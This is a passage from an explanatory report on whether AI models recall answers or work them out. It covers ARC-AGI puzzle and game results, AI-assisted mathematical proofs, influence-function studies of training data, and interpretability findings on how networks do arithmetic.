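Voting contributed more than the later steps. The standard test gives TRM 1,000 altered versions of each grid, reverses the alterations in its answers and takes the most common answer. When TRM instead answered each grid once, unaltered and without a vote, its score fell from 40% to 29.25%. Voting can help even when a model is usually wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are correct and the other 700 are nearly all different, the correct answer is still the most common.

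A person taking the test studies a puzzle's demonstrations and then solves its test grid. HRM and TRM instead learn each puzzle's rule during training, from demonstrations that include those of the test puzzles. Each puzzle also gets its own learned list of numbers, called a puzzle embedding. At test time, the network receives the test grid and the embedding but no demonstrations. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the embedding is the only link between the demonstrations and the test grid.

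When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM the wrong embedding, or a blank one, it solved no puzzles. This shows that the network's information about a particular rule depends on training. It doesn't show that the network reasons badly, because nobody could tell which rule to apply without the demonstrations or the right embedding. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the embedding may work like a key that retrieves a small program for the network to run, though they didn't examine the network's internal states.

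TRM can't have recalled the test answers, because they weren't in its training data, but it could have stored the demonstrations. A full-size grid has 900 cells and ten possible colours, so it contains at most about 3,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, TRM's 7 million parameters could hold about 4,700 such grids. 1,000 puzzles with three demonstrations each have only 3,000 output grids, so limited capacity did not force even this small network to find rules.

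So TRM learned procedures that worked on new grids, but training had to adjust its parameters to find each one. It would need more training to solve a puzzle with a new rule. The training method is the closest thing here to what this report calls a meta-strategy, and the loop applies the procedures that training found.

Other small systems suggest that this way of training matters more than the recursive design. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that also trains on the test puzzles' demonstrations and has an embedding for each puzzle. It writes its answer one token at a time instead of refining a whole grid, and Vakde reports that it does as well as HRM and TRM. CompressARC trains on one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training. It looks for a short description of the puzzle, following the minimum description length principle, and solves about 20–34% of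 ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters that learned from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions. At each step the player receives a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player has to work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win, so it can't prepare an embedding for each game in advance, as TRM does for each puzzle.

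The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number that people took when they first saw the game. A player scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline. This is closer to Chollet's idea than counting correct answers is, because it penalises a player that needs a lot of practice.

Success on the older puzzles didn't guarantee success on the games, as these results from ARC Prize show.

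| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

GPT-5.6 could find rules from demonstrations but could barely find them by exploring. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

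This is good evidence against recall. A stored list of moves would not work in a game the model had never seen, and a model that tried actions at random would need far more actions than a person does. Writing down a game's rules and then planning with them also fits the definition of a meta-strategy, because the same method builds a different procedure for each game.

### How much depends on the model's working notes

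Astra's score of 99.9% depended on the software that connected it to the games. The Foundation's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long histories. The model's parameters are the same with both set-ups. Faisal gives the scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Standard set-up | With adapter |
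|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no rules for the games, and preserving the reasoning doesn't help every model as much. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, its score only tripled (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A better explanation is that Astra works out a game's rules over many moves and has to work some of them out again when it loses its reasoning. Losing its reasoning would affect a model much less if it recognised each game and recalled the solution.

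Constantin reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". This could mean that Astra needed little deliberation before each move, or that it did much of its work in the material that the adapter preserved. We can't determine which from the score or from Astra's reported architecture, which a later section discusses.

Other teams have supplied part of the strategy. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this software and 95.35% with it. Part of that gain came from rerunning the model with more reasoning on any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Still, the model had useful abilities that it didn't apply without help. The same was true of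 GPT-4, which did better at sums in base 9 when it was given worked examples.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for the games without training its parameters on the test games. It tests its guesses with short series of actions, and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that people can read. TRM instead stores its knowledge of a new rule in its parameters. Both can apply a rule to new cases, but only Frieder's system finds the rule while taking the test.

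It is harder to check whether a model could have practised on similar games. ARC Prize (2026) argues that nobody can memorise the games because it keeps a set of them hidden. This prevents a model from recalling the hidden games, but it could still have trained on thousands of similar ones, which is one of the ways to inflate skill that Chollet warned about. For example, the winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest relied heavily on artificial puzzles. The games' score counts a model's actions during the test but not its earlier practice, so a model can beat the median person without learning as efficiently as people do.

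### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a different kind of unseen question. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has checked the proof, as VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). VentureBeat also reported that, in the same month, AI systems helped prove that major classes of algebraic problems differ in how much computation they need.

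The month before, OpenAI had released AI-written results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly one in eleven.

A model can't have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Answering "true" without a proof would have shown nothing, since a model could have learned from a textbook that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis. Text that merely resembles a proof will also fail, because a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. For less famous problems, there is a small chance that experts overlooked a published solution. That could explain a few of the 372 results, but hardly hundreds of them, and not the proof of the Riemann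 hypothesis.

Most of the results can't have come from trying examples either. A computer can sometimes refute a general statement just by searching for a case where the statement fails. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples of this kind, and most of the others prove or disprove a statement by general argument.

A new proof may consist largely of known techniques. It might combine a lemma from one field with a method from another, both of which might be in the training data. Combining them in a new way would still be systematic generalisation, not memorisation. Human mathematicians also build on existing methods. It remains uncertain whether the model invented any of the main ideas or rearranged old ones.

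In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers this a fundamental limit. Zahavy argues that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions about gravity but could not have come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from. The later proofs don't refute this argument, since a proof starts from accepted axioms. The games challenge it more directly, because a player has to guess at hidden rules from a few observations. But their rules involve only familiar ideas such as objects and movement, while Einstein needed a new concept of gravity. Faisal reports that the Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test what it calls the "invention gap" and aims to release it in early 2027.

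Repeated attempts can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and a computer checks every attempt. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance requires a good strategy. If a proof has 100 steps with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to proceed, far too many to try at random.

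Part of that strategy may come from people. VentureBeat reports that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. If a mathematician suggests the approach that works, the model deserves credit for carrying it out but less for finding it. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, so outsiders can't judge how much help the model had with the rest or which approaches it rejected.

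The proofs also provide little evidence about looped models. A system that works on a proof for hours can write a long chain of thought and revise it, so it doesn't need to do the whole computation in its internal states. Its developers may have trained it on far more than standard data, including problems with checked solutions. To find out how much of a proof is new, a researcher would need to search that training data for the closest arguments.

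## Can an answer be traced to the training data?

Another way to tell whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is to search the training data for the documents that made that answer likely. Those documents should contain the answer if the model recalled it, but may only show the method applied to other cases if the model worked it out. Few outsiders can do this search, because many developers keep their training data private.

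### Training with and without a document

The direct method is to train some models with a document and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues did this on a small scale, and *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

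Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. If models trained on a news report predict 80% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 35%, the score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

For each of three collections of text, the team trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. An old press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice written from a template scored only 0.04, because models could learn the template from many near-copies of the notice.

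In the modulo-7 example, the lookup table scores 1 on 4+4 and the algorithm scores 0. But a low score doesn't show that a model has a procedure. Models recall that Paris is the capital of France, yet removing one of the thousands of documents that mention it would change almost nothing. A tester would have to remove all of them to detect the memorisation.

### Estimating influence without retraining

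Retraining a large model hundreds of times to study one answer is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of retraining instead. They estimate how the model's parameters would change if training gave one document slightly more weight, and then how that change would affect the probability of the answer.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the average of 100 numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 9. The 9 is 4 above the average and has a weight of 1/100, so removing it should lower the parameter by about 0.04, to 4.96. The true new average is 491/99, which is also 4.96 to two decimal places. If the training data are only 2, 4 and 9, the average is still 5, but the same method predicts that removing the 9 gives 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67, when the true new average is 3. The estimate is reliable when each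 example is a small part of the training data.

For a language model, the formula is:

influence = −a · H⁻¹ · d

Here d describes how the model's loss on the document changes with each parameter, and a does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H contains the curvatures of the training loss, which matter because parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced approximations that work for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The approximations treat the layers as independent of each other and ignore the attention parameters, which control how a model uses earlier tokens. The method also assumes that a document's effect grows in proportion to its weight.

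### Factual answers and worked calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered the whole written answer.

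| Result | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 22 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For the slope questions, the influential documents included a short JavaScript function and a textbook exercise, both using the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). The same documents tended to influence different slope questions. In the smaller model, the influence scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. To check whether similar wording caused this, the team added questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.05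 with those of the real slope questions.

The result was weaker for equations. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of equation questions had a higher correlation than Ruis and colleagues found between an equation question and a control question, so they attributed most of the similarity to superficial features. For slope questions in the larger model, 138 of 190 pairs passed a similar test.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents, rather than by retrieving answers. For example, a worksheet on the order of operations was among the ten most influential documents for 11 of the 20 sums, though it contains a step from only one of them (5 − 3 = 2). Its influence on the others must have come from something else, such as its method or format.

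The correlations appeared only between questions of the same type. Documents that helped with slopes didn't generally help with equations. The study therefore supports the idea that these models learned procedures, but provides no evidence of a meta-strategy.

### Could recalled sums go unnoticed?

The sample contained only part of the training data, so it might have lacked documents with the answers to the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, because they found answers to individual steps in documents that ranked low. For the smaller model, they found 43 documents with the answer to a step, and 9 of these ranked in the top 0.02%. Of the 73 documents with the answer to a factual question, 35 ranked that high. For the larger model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, but these are too few documents to support much of a contrast.

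A document might also rank low because of a weakness in the method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact appeared in only one document, the kind of influence function that Ruis and colleagues used ranked that document first 70% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, only 45% of those documents were among the 50 highest-ranked. For invented rules, no method of this general type found more than 32% of the sources. Simple sums appear in many documents, so influence functions may miss the sources even if a model recalls the sums.

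Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If a model predicts a token with probability p, the usual loss multiplies that token's contribution by 1 − p. Suppose a model is 99% sure that 2 follows "5 − 3 =". For that token, the document containing the sum gets only 1% of the credit it would get under an alternative measure, the log-odds. An obscure date that the model predicts with 50% confidence would keep half of its credit. Documents containing easy sums could therefore rank below documents containing obscure facts, even if the model recalls both.

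Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document increased the share of true sources that were found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Repeating the study by Ruis and colleagues with both changes would show whether the missing sums move up the ranking. The objection doesn't explain why documents containing the slope formula ranked so high.

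### Do the estimates predict what happens after removal?

An influence score estimates how a model would have behaved if it had been trained without a particular document. Researchers can test these estimates by removing documents, retraining the model and comparing the results. Ruis and colleagues did this with 8,000 reading-comprehension examples used to fine-tune a model (train it further). After they removed the 2,000 most influential examples, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after they removed 2,000 at random. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar success with false facts planted in the training data. Removing the ten highest-ranked documents for each fact made the retrained model repeat it less often than removing documents chosen by simpler methods.

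Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, however, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to the approximations, uncertainty about whether training has settled, and the possibility that a change in parameters may not change behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters, and found that earlier methods predicted the resulting change in the model's loss no better than guessing. This is a harder test than removing the highest-ranked examples, because random portions have similar effects and the method has to predict the small differences between them.

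Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, follows a document's effect through every training step and repeats the same random choices in each run. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on small models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full training run, the correlation was about 0.2, which could be chance. Over periods of 100 steps, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

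Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual pieces of text hardly carried over from one training run to another, with correlations of at most 0.09, although patterns for whole types of text did. A model may therefore learn the same thing from different documents in each run, but from the same kind of document. The finding by Ruis and colleagues that documents containing methods are influential is about a kind of document, so it is safer than any claim about a particular web page.

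### Does code teach reasoning?

Ruis and colleagues found that documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared over ten times as often as chance would predict among those that most influenced answers to reasoning questions. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as expected. But code was just as common among the documents that made the answers less likely, and it was over-represented for control questions that needed no reasoning. These rankings show that code affects answers to reasoning questions, but not that it improves them.

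Training experiments provide more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either dataset, then briefly trained both on the same arithmetic data. The model that began with code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion parameters learn language, code and mathematics faster if they first train on abstract data generated by simple procedures. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult maths examples and easy code examples improved reasoning in both subjects. Such transfer is closer to what a meta-strategy would require, though a shared skill such as keeping track of variables could also explain it.

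### Matching phrases

Searching the training data for phrases from the question and answer takes less compute. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired related phrases from questions and answers, then counted how often both appeared in the same document of the Pile. If a question phrase appears in 1,000 documents and the answer phrase appears in 300 of those, the pair gets a value of 0.3. They then checked whether models assigned higher probabilities to answers with higher values.

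The link was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for the MMLU exam and not significant for translation. It strengthened with model size only for trivia. These results fit the idea that factual answers depend most on recall. However, the method counts any weak link as generalisation, and a model that answers badly could also show a weak link. The models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K maths problems, so the study provides little evidence about successful reasoning.

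*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and its 4.6 trillion training tokens, usually within five seconds. In one example, a model correctly solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. The tool found the line calculating this number, 210, word for word in the training data. The model may have copied the line or calculated the number itself, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the training text affected the answer.

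Failing to find a match is no more conclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code was enough to stop the tool from identifying its source. A solution that a model copied with the names changed could therefore seem original.

### Influence on each pass of a loop

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapts a simpler influence method to looped models. The original method gives each training example one score, the sum of its effects on all passes. If an example has an effect of +3 on early passes and −3 on late ones, it scores 0 and seems irrelevant. The new method reports the effect on each pass separately.

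In a looped model trained on sudoku, training examples influenced later passes more strongly when the test puzzle was hard. Hard training puzzles also had about twice as much influence on themselves as easy ones did, which the researchers treat as a sign of memorisation. Puzzles with more influence on themselves also tended to have more influence on other puzzles, with a correlation of 0.92. This might mean that memorised examples help with new ones, but both scores rise when an example has a large effect on the parameters, so some of the correlation comes from the method itself.

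The team also studied a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. On school maths problems, the last pass usually accounted for at least half of the total influence, however many passes the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps track of its progress through the loop. A simpler explanation is that the model's state settles. In the earlier example, where each pass replaces s with 0.5s + u, every pass halves the effect of earlier changes, so the last pass accounts for about half of the total.

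Neither experiment compared looped models with ordinary ones. Researchers could test whether looped models depend less on documents that contain the answer by training both kinds on the same text, then removing those documents and retraining. Influence scores alone wouldn't be enough. Kaissis and colleagues point out that their scores don't guarantee what removing an example would do.

### A procedure also comes from data

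Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how an answer can depend on training data without being recalled from it. They trained models to multiply and then add, but tested them on problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3 to get 156. No training example used this order. They then continued training a model that had just begun to solve such problems, leaving out one type of training material.

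| Material removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Descriptions of calculations in words | 144 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

Without worked examples in its training data, the model solved none of the test problems, even though those examples included none of them. Part of the drop may come from format, because the examples were laid out in the same way as the test. Even so, the model depended on its training data to solve the problems but did not recall the answers from it.

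A strict choice between memory and reasoning therefore leaves out the most common case. *SoK* notes that all learning from data involves both extracting information and generalising from it, with no clear line between memorisation and generalisation. A more useful question is what a model can no longer answer when particular documents are missing from its training data. If it recalls an answer, it should fail on that question once every document stating the answer is removed, but keep its answers to similar questions. If it uses a procedure, it should still answer without those documents, but fail on the whole class of questions if it was trained without examples of the method.

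## Can we see which procedure a model is running?

Altered questions and training documents provide evidence about a model from the outside. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also record and change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this to try to work out which steps a network takes. Their evidence comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest: a probe can read some information from the model's state, a change to the state changes the answer as predicted, or an account of the whole mechanism predicts both the model's successes and its errors.

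### Reading a state, changing it and predicting errors

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. To find out whether a layer holds the sum of two numbers, the researcher runs the model on many addition problems, records the layer's state each time and trains the probe to predict the sum from that state. If the probe also succeeds on problems outside its training set, the layer holds the sum.

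But the model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose a network answers questions modulo 7 from a stored table, and part of its state happens to record whether the first number is odd. A probe could read this perfectly, but if no later layer uses it, flipping it wouldn't change any answer. A large probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. The state has to contain the 3 and the 5 for the network to find the right cell, so a powerful probe could learn to add them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had done the addition. Very simple probes reduce this risk.

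Causal interventions provide stronger evidence. In a common version, activation patching, the researcher copies a state from one run of the model into another. For example, if a layer holds the sum modulo 7, copying its state from a run on 2+2 into a run on 3+5 should change the answer from 1 to 4. This would show that the layer's state controls the answer, but not how the model arrived at that state. A lookup table and an algorithm could both pass this test, because each has to hold its result somewhere before answering.

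To tell them apart, the researcher needs to describe the earlier steps in enough detail to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. For the partial rules in the modulo-7 example, a complete description would predict the wrong answer 0 for 4+4 and the right answer for 2+5.

### Addition by rotation

The best-known complete account of a network's procedure is for the network in the first section that memorised its training examples before it learned a general algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

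The network adds by turning around a circle. In arithmetic modulo 7, each step of 1 is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 4 sits at 205.7 degrees. Adding another 4 means turning a further 205.7 degrees, to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees. That is the position of 1, the correct answer to 4+4. The network doesn't have to subtract 7, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

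The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For the numbers a and b, and a frequency w that sets how far each step turns, it computes:

- cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores every possible answer c with cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. If each step is 1/113 of a turn, the number after the correct answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, on which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

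Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing or removing parts of the network. Loss is close to 0 when the network is confident and correct, and would be 4.73 if it gave all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas for the rotations | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five circles in the output | 0.00000007 |
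| Remove the directions that carry the five circles | 5.27 |

Keeping only the circles slightly improved the network, and removing them made it worse than guessing. This is the strongest grade of evidence, because the formulas can replace most of the network.

The team also measured how much the network relied on rotations at each stage of training, by removing the five circles from its output and testing it on the training examples. For the first 1,400 epochs this barely affected its performance, so the network was answering from memory. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the circles hurt performance more and more, although the network still failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only afterwards, as training removed the memorised material. The general algorithm was therefore forming for thousands of epochs before the network improved on new pairs.

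The finished algorithm is a procedure that also uses a stored table, like Levesque's Book B. The table holds the position of each of the 113 numbers on each circle. The network stores these positions once for each number, not once for each pair, so they work for pairs that weren't in its training data.

### Narrow rules in larger models

Models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined Llama3-8B and three other language models without training them further on arithmetic. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found the important parts of each model by patching in states from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =".

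In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Layers in the second half of the network then build up the answer there. When researchers kept these components and replaced everything else with average values, the model retained 96% of its performance on their measure. A probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards.

Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range.

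Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour results from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, the team switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy on the prompts that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the team examined.

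The account predicts the effects of damaging the model better than it predicts which sums an undamaged model will get wrong. The team expected that too few rules might apply to the prompts the model failed, but those prompts had more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right. The rules did give the correct answer slightly less total support on the failed prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Llama3-8B had room to memorise the sums, since a table of all those up to 1,000 would take only about 0.03% of its capacity. It instead learned rules that each cover many sums, like the partial rules in the modulo-7 example.

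### Rough size and last digit

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in language models as closer to an algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase corresponds to its size, and its position around the staircase repeats at regular intervals. They propose that the models add by rotating these helices, much as the small network rotates its circles, and report strong causal evidence that the helix matters for addition and subtraction.

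Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* also describes a language model that adds numbers using several circles in parallel, including circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. When the model adds 6 and 8, the circle of 10 gives 4, the last digit of 14. The circle of 5 also gives 4, by adding 1 and 3, the remainders when 6 and 8 are divided by 5. Goodfire treats pictures of these circles as only correlational evidence, and then pushes the model's state along all of them at once to test whether they affect the answer.

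Circles of 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish 4 from 14 or 24, so the model also needs information about size. In 2025 Anthropic found that one of its models adds along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. For 48 + 37, the first path might narrow the answer to between 80 and 89. The last digit must be 5, because 8 + 7 = 15, and 85 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

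Neither path needs to store the sum of 48 and 37. The last-digit path can use a table of a hundred single-digit sums, and the other path only has to estimate the total closely enough to pick out one number with the right last digit. Together they form a procedure that works for many sums but fails when the estimate is too rough. If a model adds this way, many of its mistakes should be off by exactly 10, which researchers can check.

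These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. Neurons that respond to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a path that estimates the result's rough size, and neurons that respond to certain remainders could read them from a circle. Nikankin and colleagues also regard periodic patterns as one part of a wider mechanism. In all of these accounts, the models combine stored pieces that apply to many sums.

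### Rotating states and repeating cycles

Periodic patterns also appear in looped models. Geiping and colleagues tracked the internal state of their 3.5-billion-parameter model from pass to pass for a few tokens. The state often settled at one point. Sometimes it orbited instead, as for the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. Occasionally it kept drifting in one direction, which the team suggests could help the model count its passes. The same patterns appeared when the loop started from different random states.

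The team suggested that the orbits might serve a similar purpose to the circles in networks trained on arithmetic. But they only looked at examples and didn't test whether changing an orbit changed the answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* later searched for orbits and drifts in every token of the GSM8K test questions. Only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. The long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used raised this to 0.14%. The researchers chose the thresholds for these figures by eye, but orbits were rare at every threshold they tried. The questions are full of numbers, so orbits can't be the model's usual way of doing arithmetic.

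The loop usually settles into a repeating cycle. Suppose, for example, that a block has two layers, where the first halves a number and adds 3, and the second subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the block outputs 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. At 4, the first layer turns 4 into 5 and the second turns 5 back into 4. The state after each layer has its own fixed point, so it keeps moving between 4 and 5 within each pass even though the block's output no longer changes.

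In the same study, the three looped models whose states settle all follow such cycles, but Ouro doesn't. As the state settles, each layer attends to earlier tokens in the same way on every pass. Within a single pass, attention often spreads and narrows much as it does over the whole depth of an ordinary model. This was also true of Ouro, within the range of passes it was trained on. So a looped model seems to repeat a full round of processing on each pass, instead of spreading one round over all its passes.

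This fits the premise that reusing a block pushes it towards an operation that works many times. But the spread of attention is a coarse measure, and two passes could have a similar spread while retrieving different facts. *Solve the Loop* takes the fixed points as a sign that loops approximate a computation whose answer is the point where the state stops changing. The method for finding the square root of 2 works this way, but a model that retrieves a stored fact and then keeps it will also converge, so we can't tell from convergence whether a model is calculating or recalling.

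### Looking for intermediate results

If a looped model calculates step by step, its intermediate results might show up in order. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for these results in Geiping and colleagues' model. They gave the model problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to give only the answer. It got 19% right. They then selected 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

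For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final answer is 7. A model that multiplies before adding should rank 6 above 7 in early passes and below it in later ones. Lu and colleagues translated the model's state after each pass into a ranking of possible next tokens. Both the intermediate result and the final answer rose quickly in the ranking during the first few passes, and the final answer usually ranked higher from the start. In most examples, the two briefly swapped places around the sixth pass. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the team found no clear sequence of steps.

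More passes also made little difference when the model couldn't write out its steps. Its score on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote them out.

This is weak evidence against step-by-step hidden reasoning on these problems. The problems are so small that the model could have stored many of the answers, in which case there would be no steps to find. The result also depends on how the researchers translated the states into tokens. When they passed the state after the block's fourth layer straight to the output, the top tokens included "unity" and "friendships". When they first sent the same state through the model's two closing layers, they got digits. After the block's first layer, the pattern reversed, and the direct route gave digits while the closing layers gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues accept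 that the model may reason in a way their tools can't detect.

### When do stored facts become readable?

Massoli and colleagues had more control because they trained their looped models on invented biographies. The more facts a model had stored, the more passes it took for them to become readable. Training the model to answer after every pass removed this delay.

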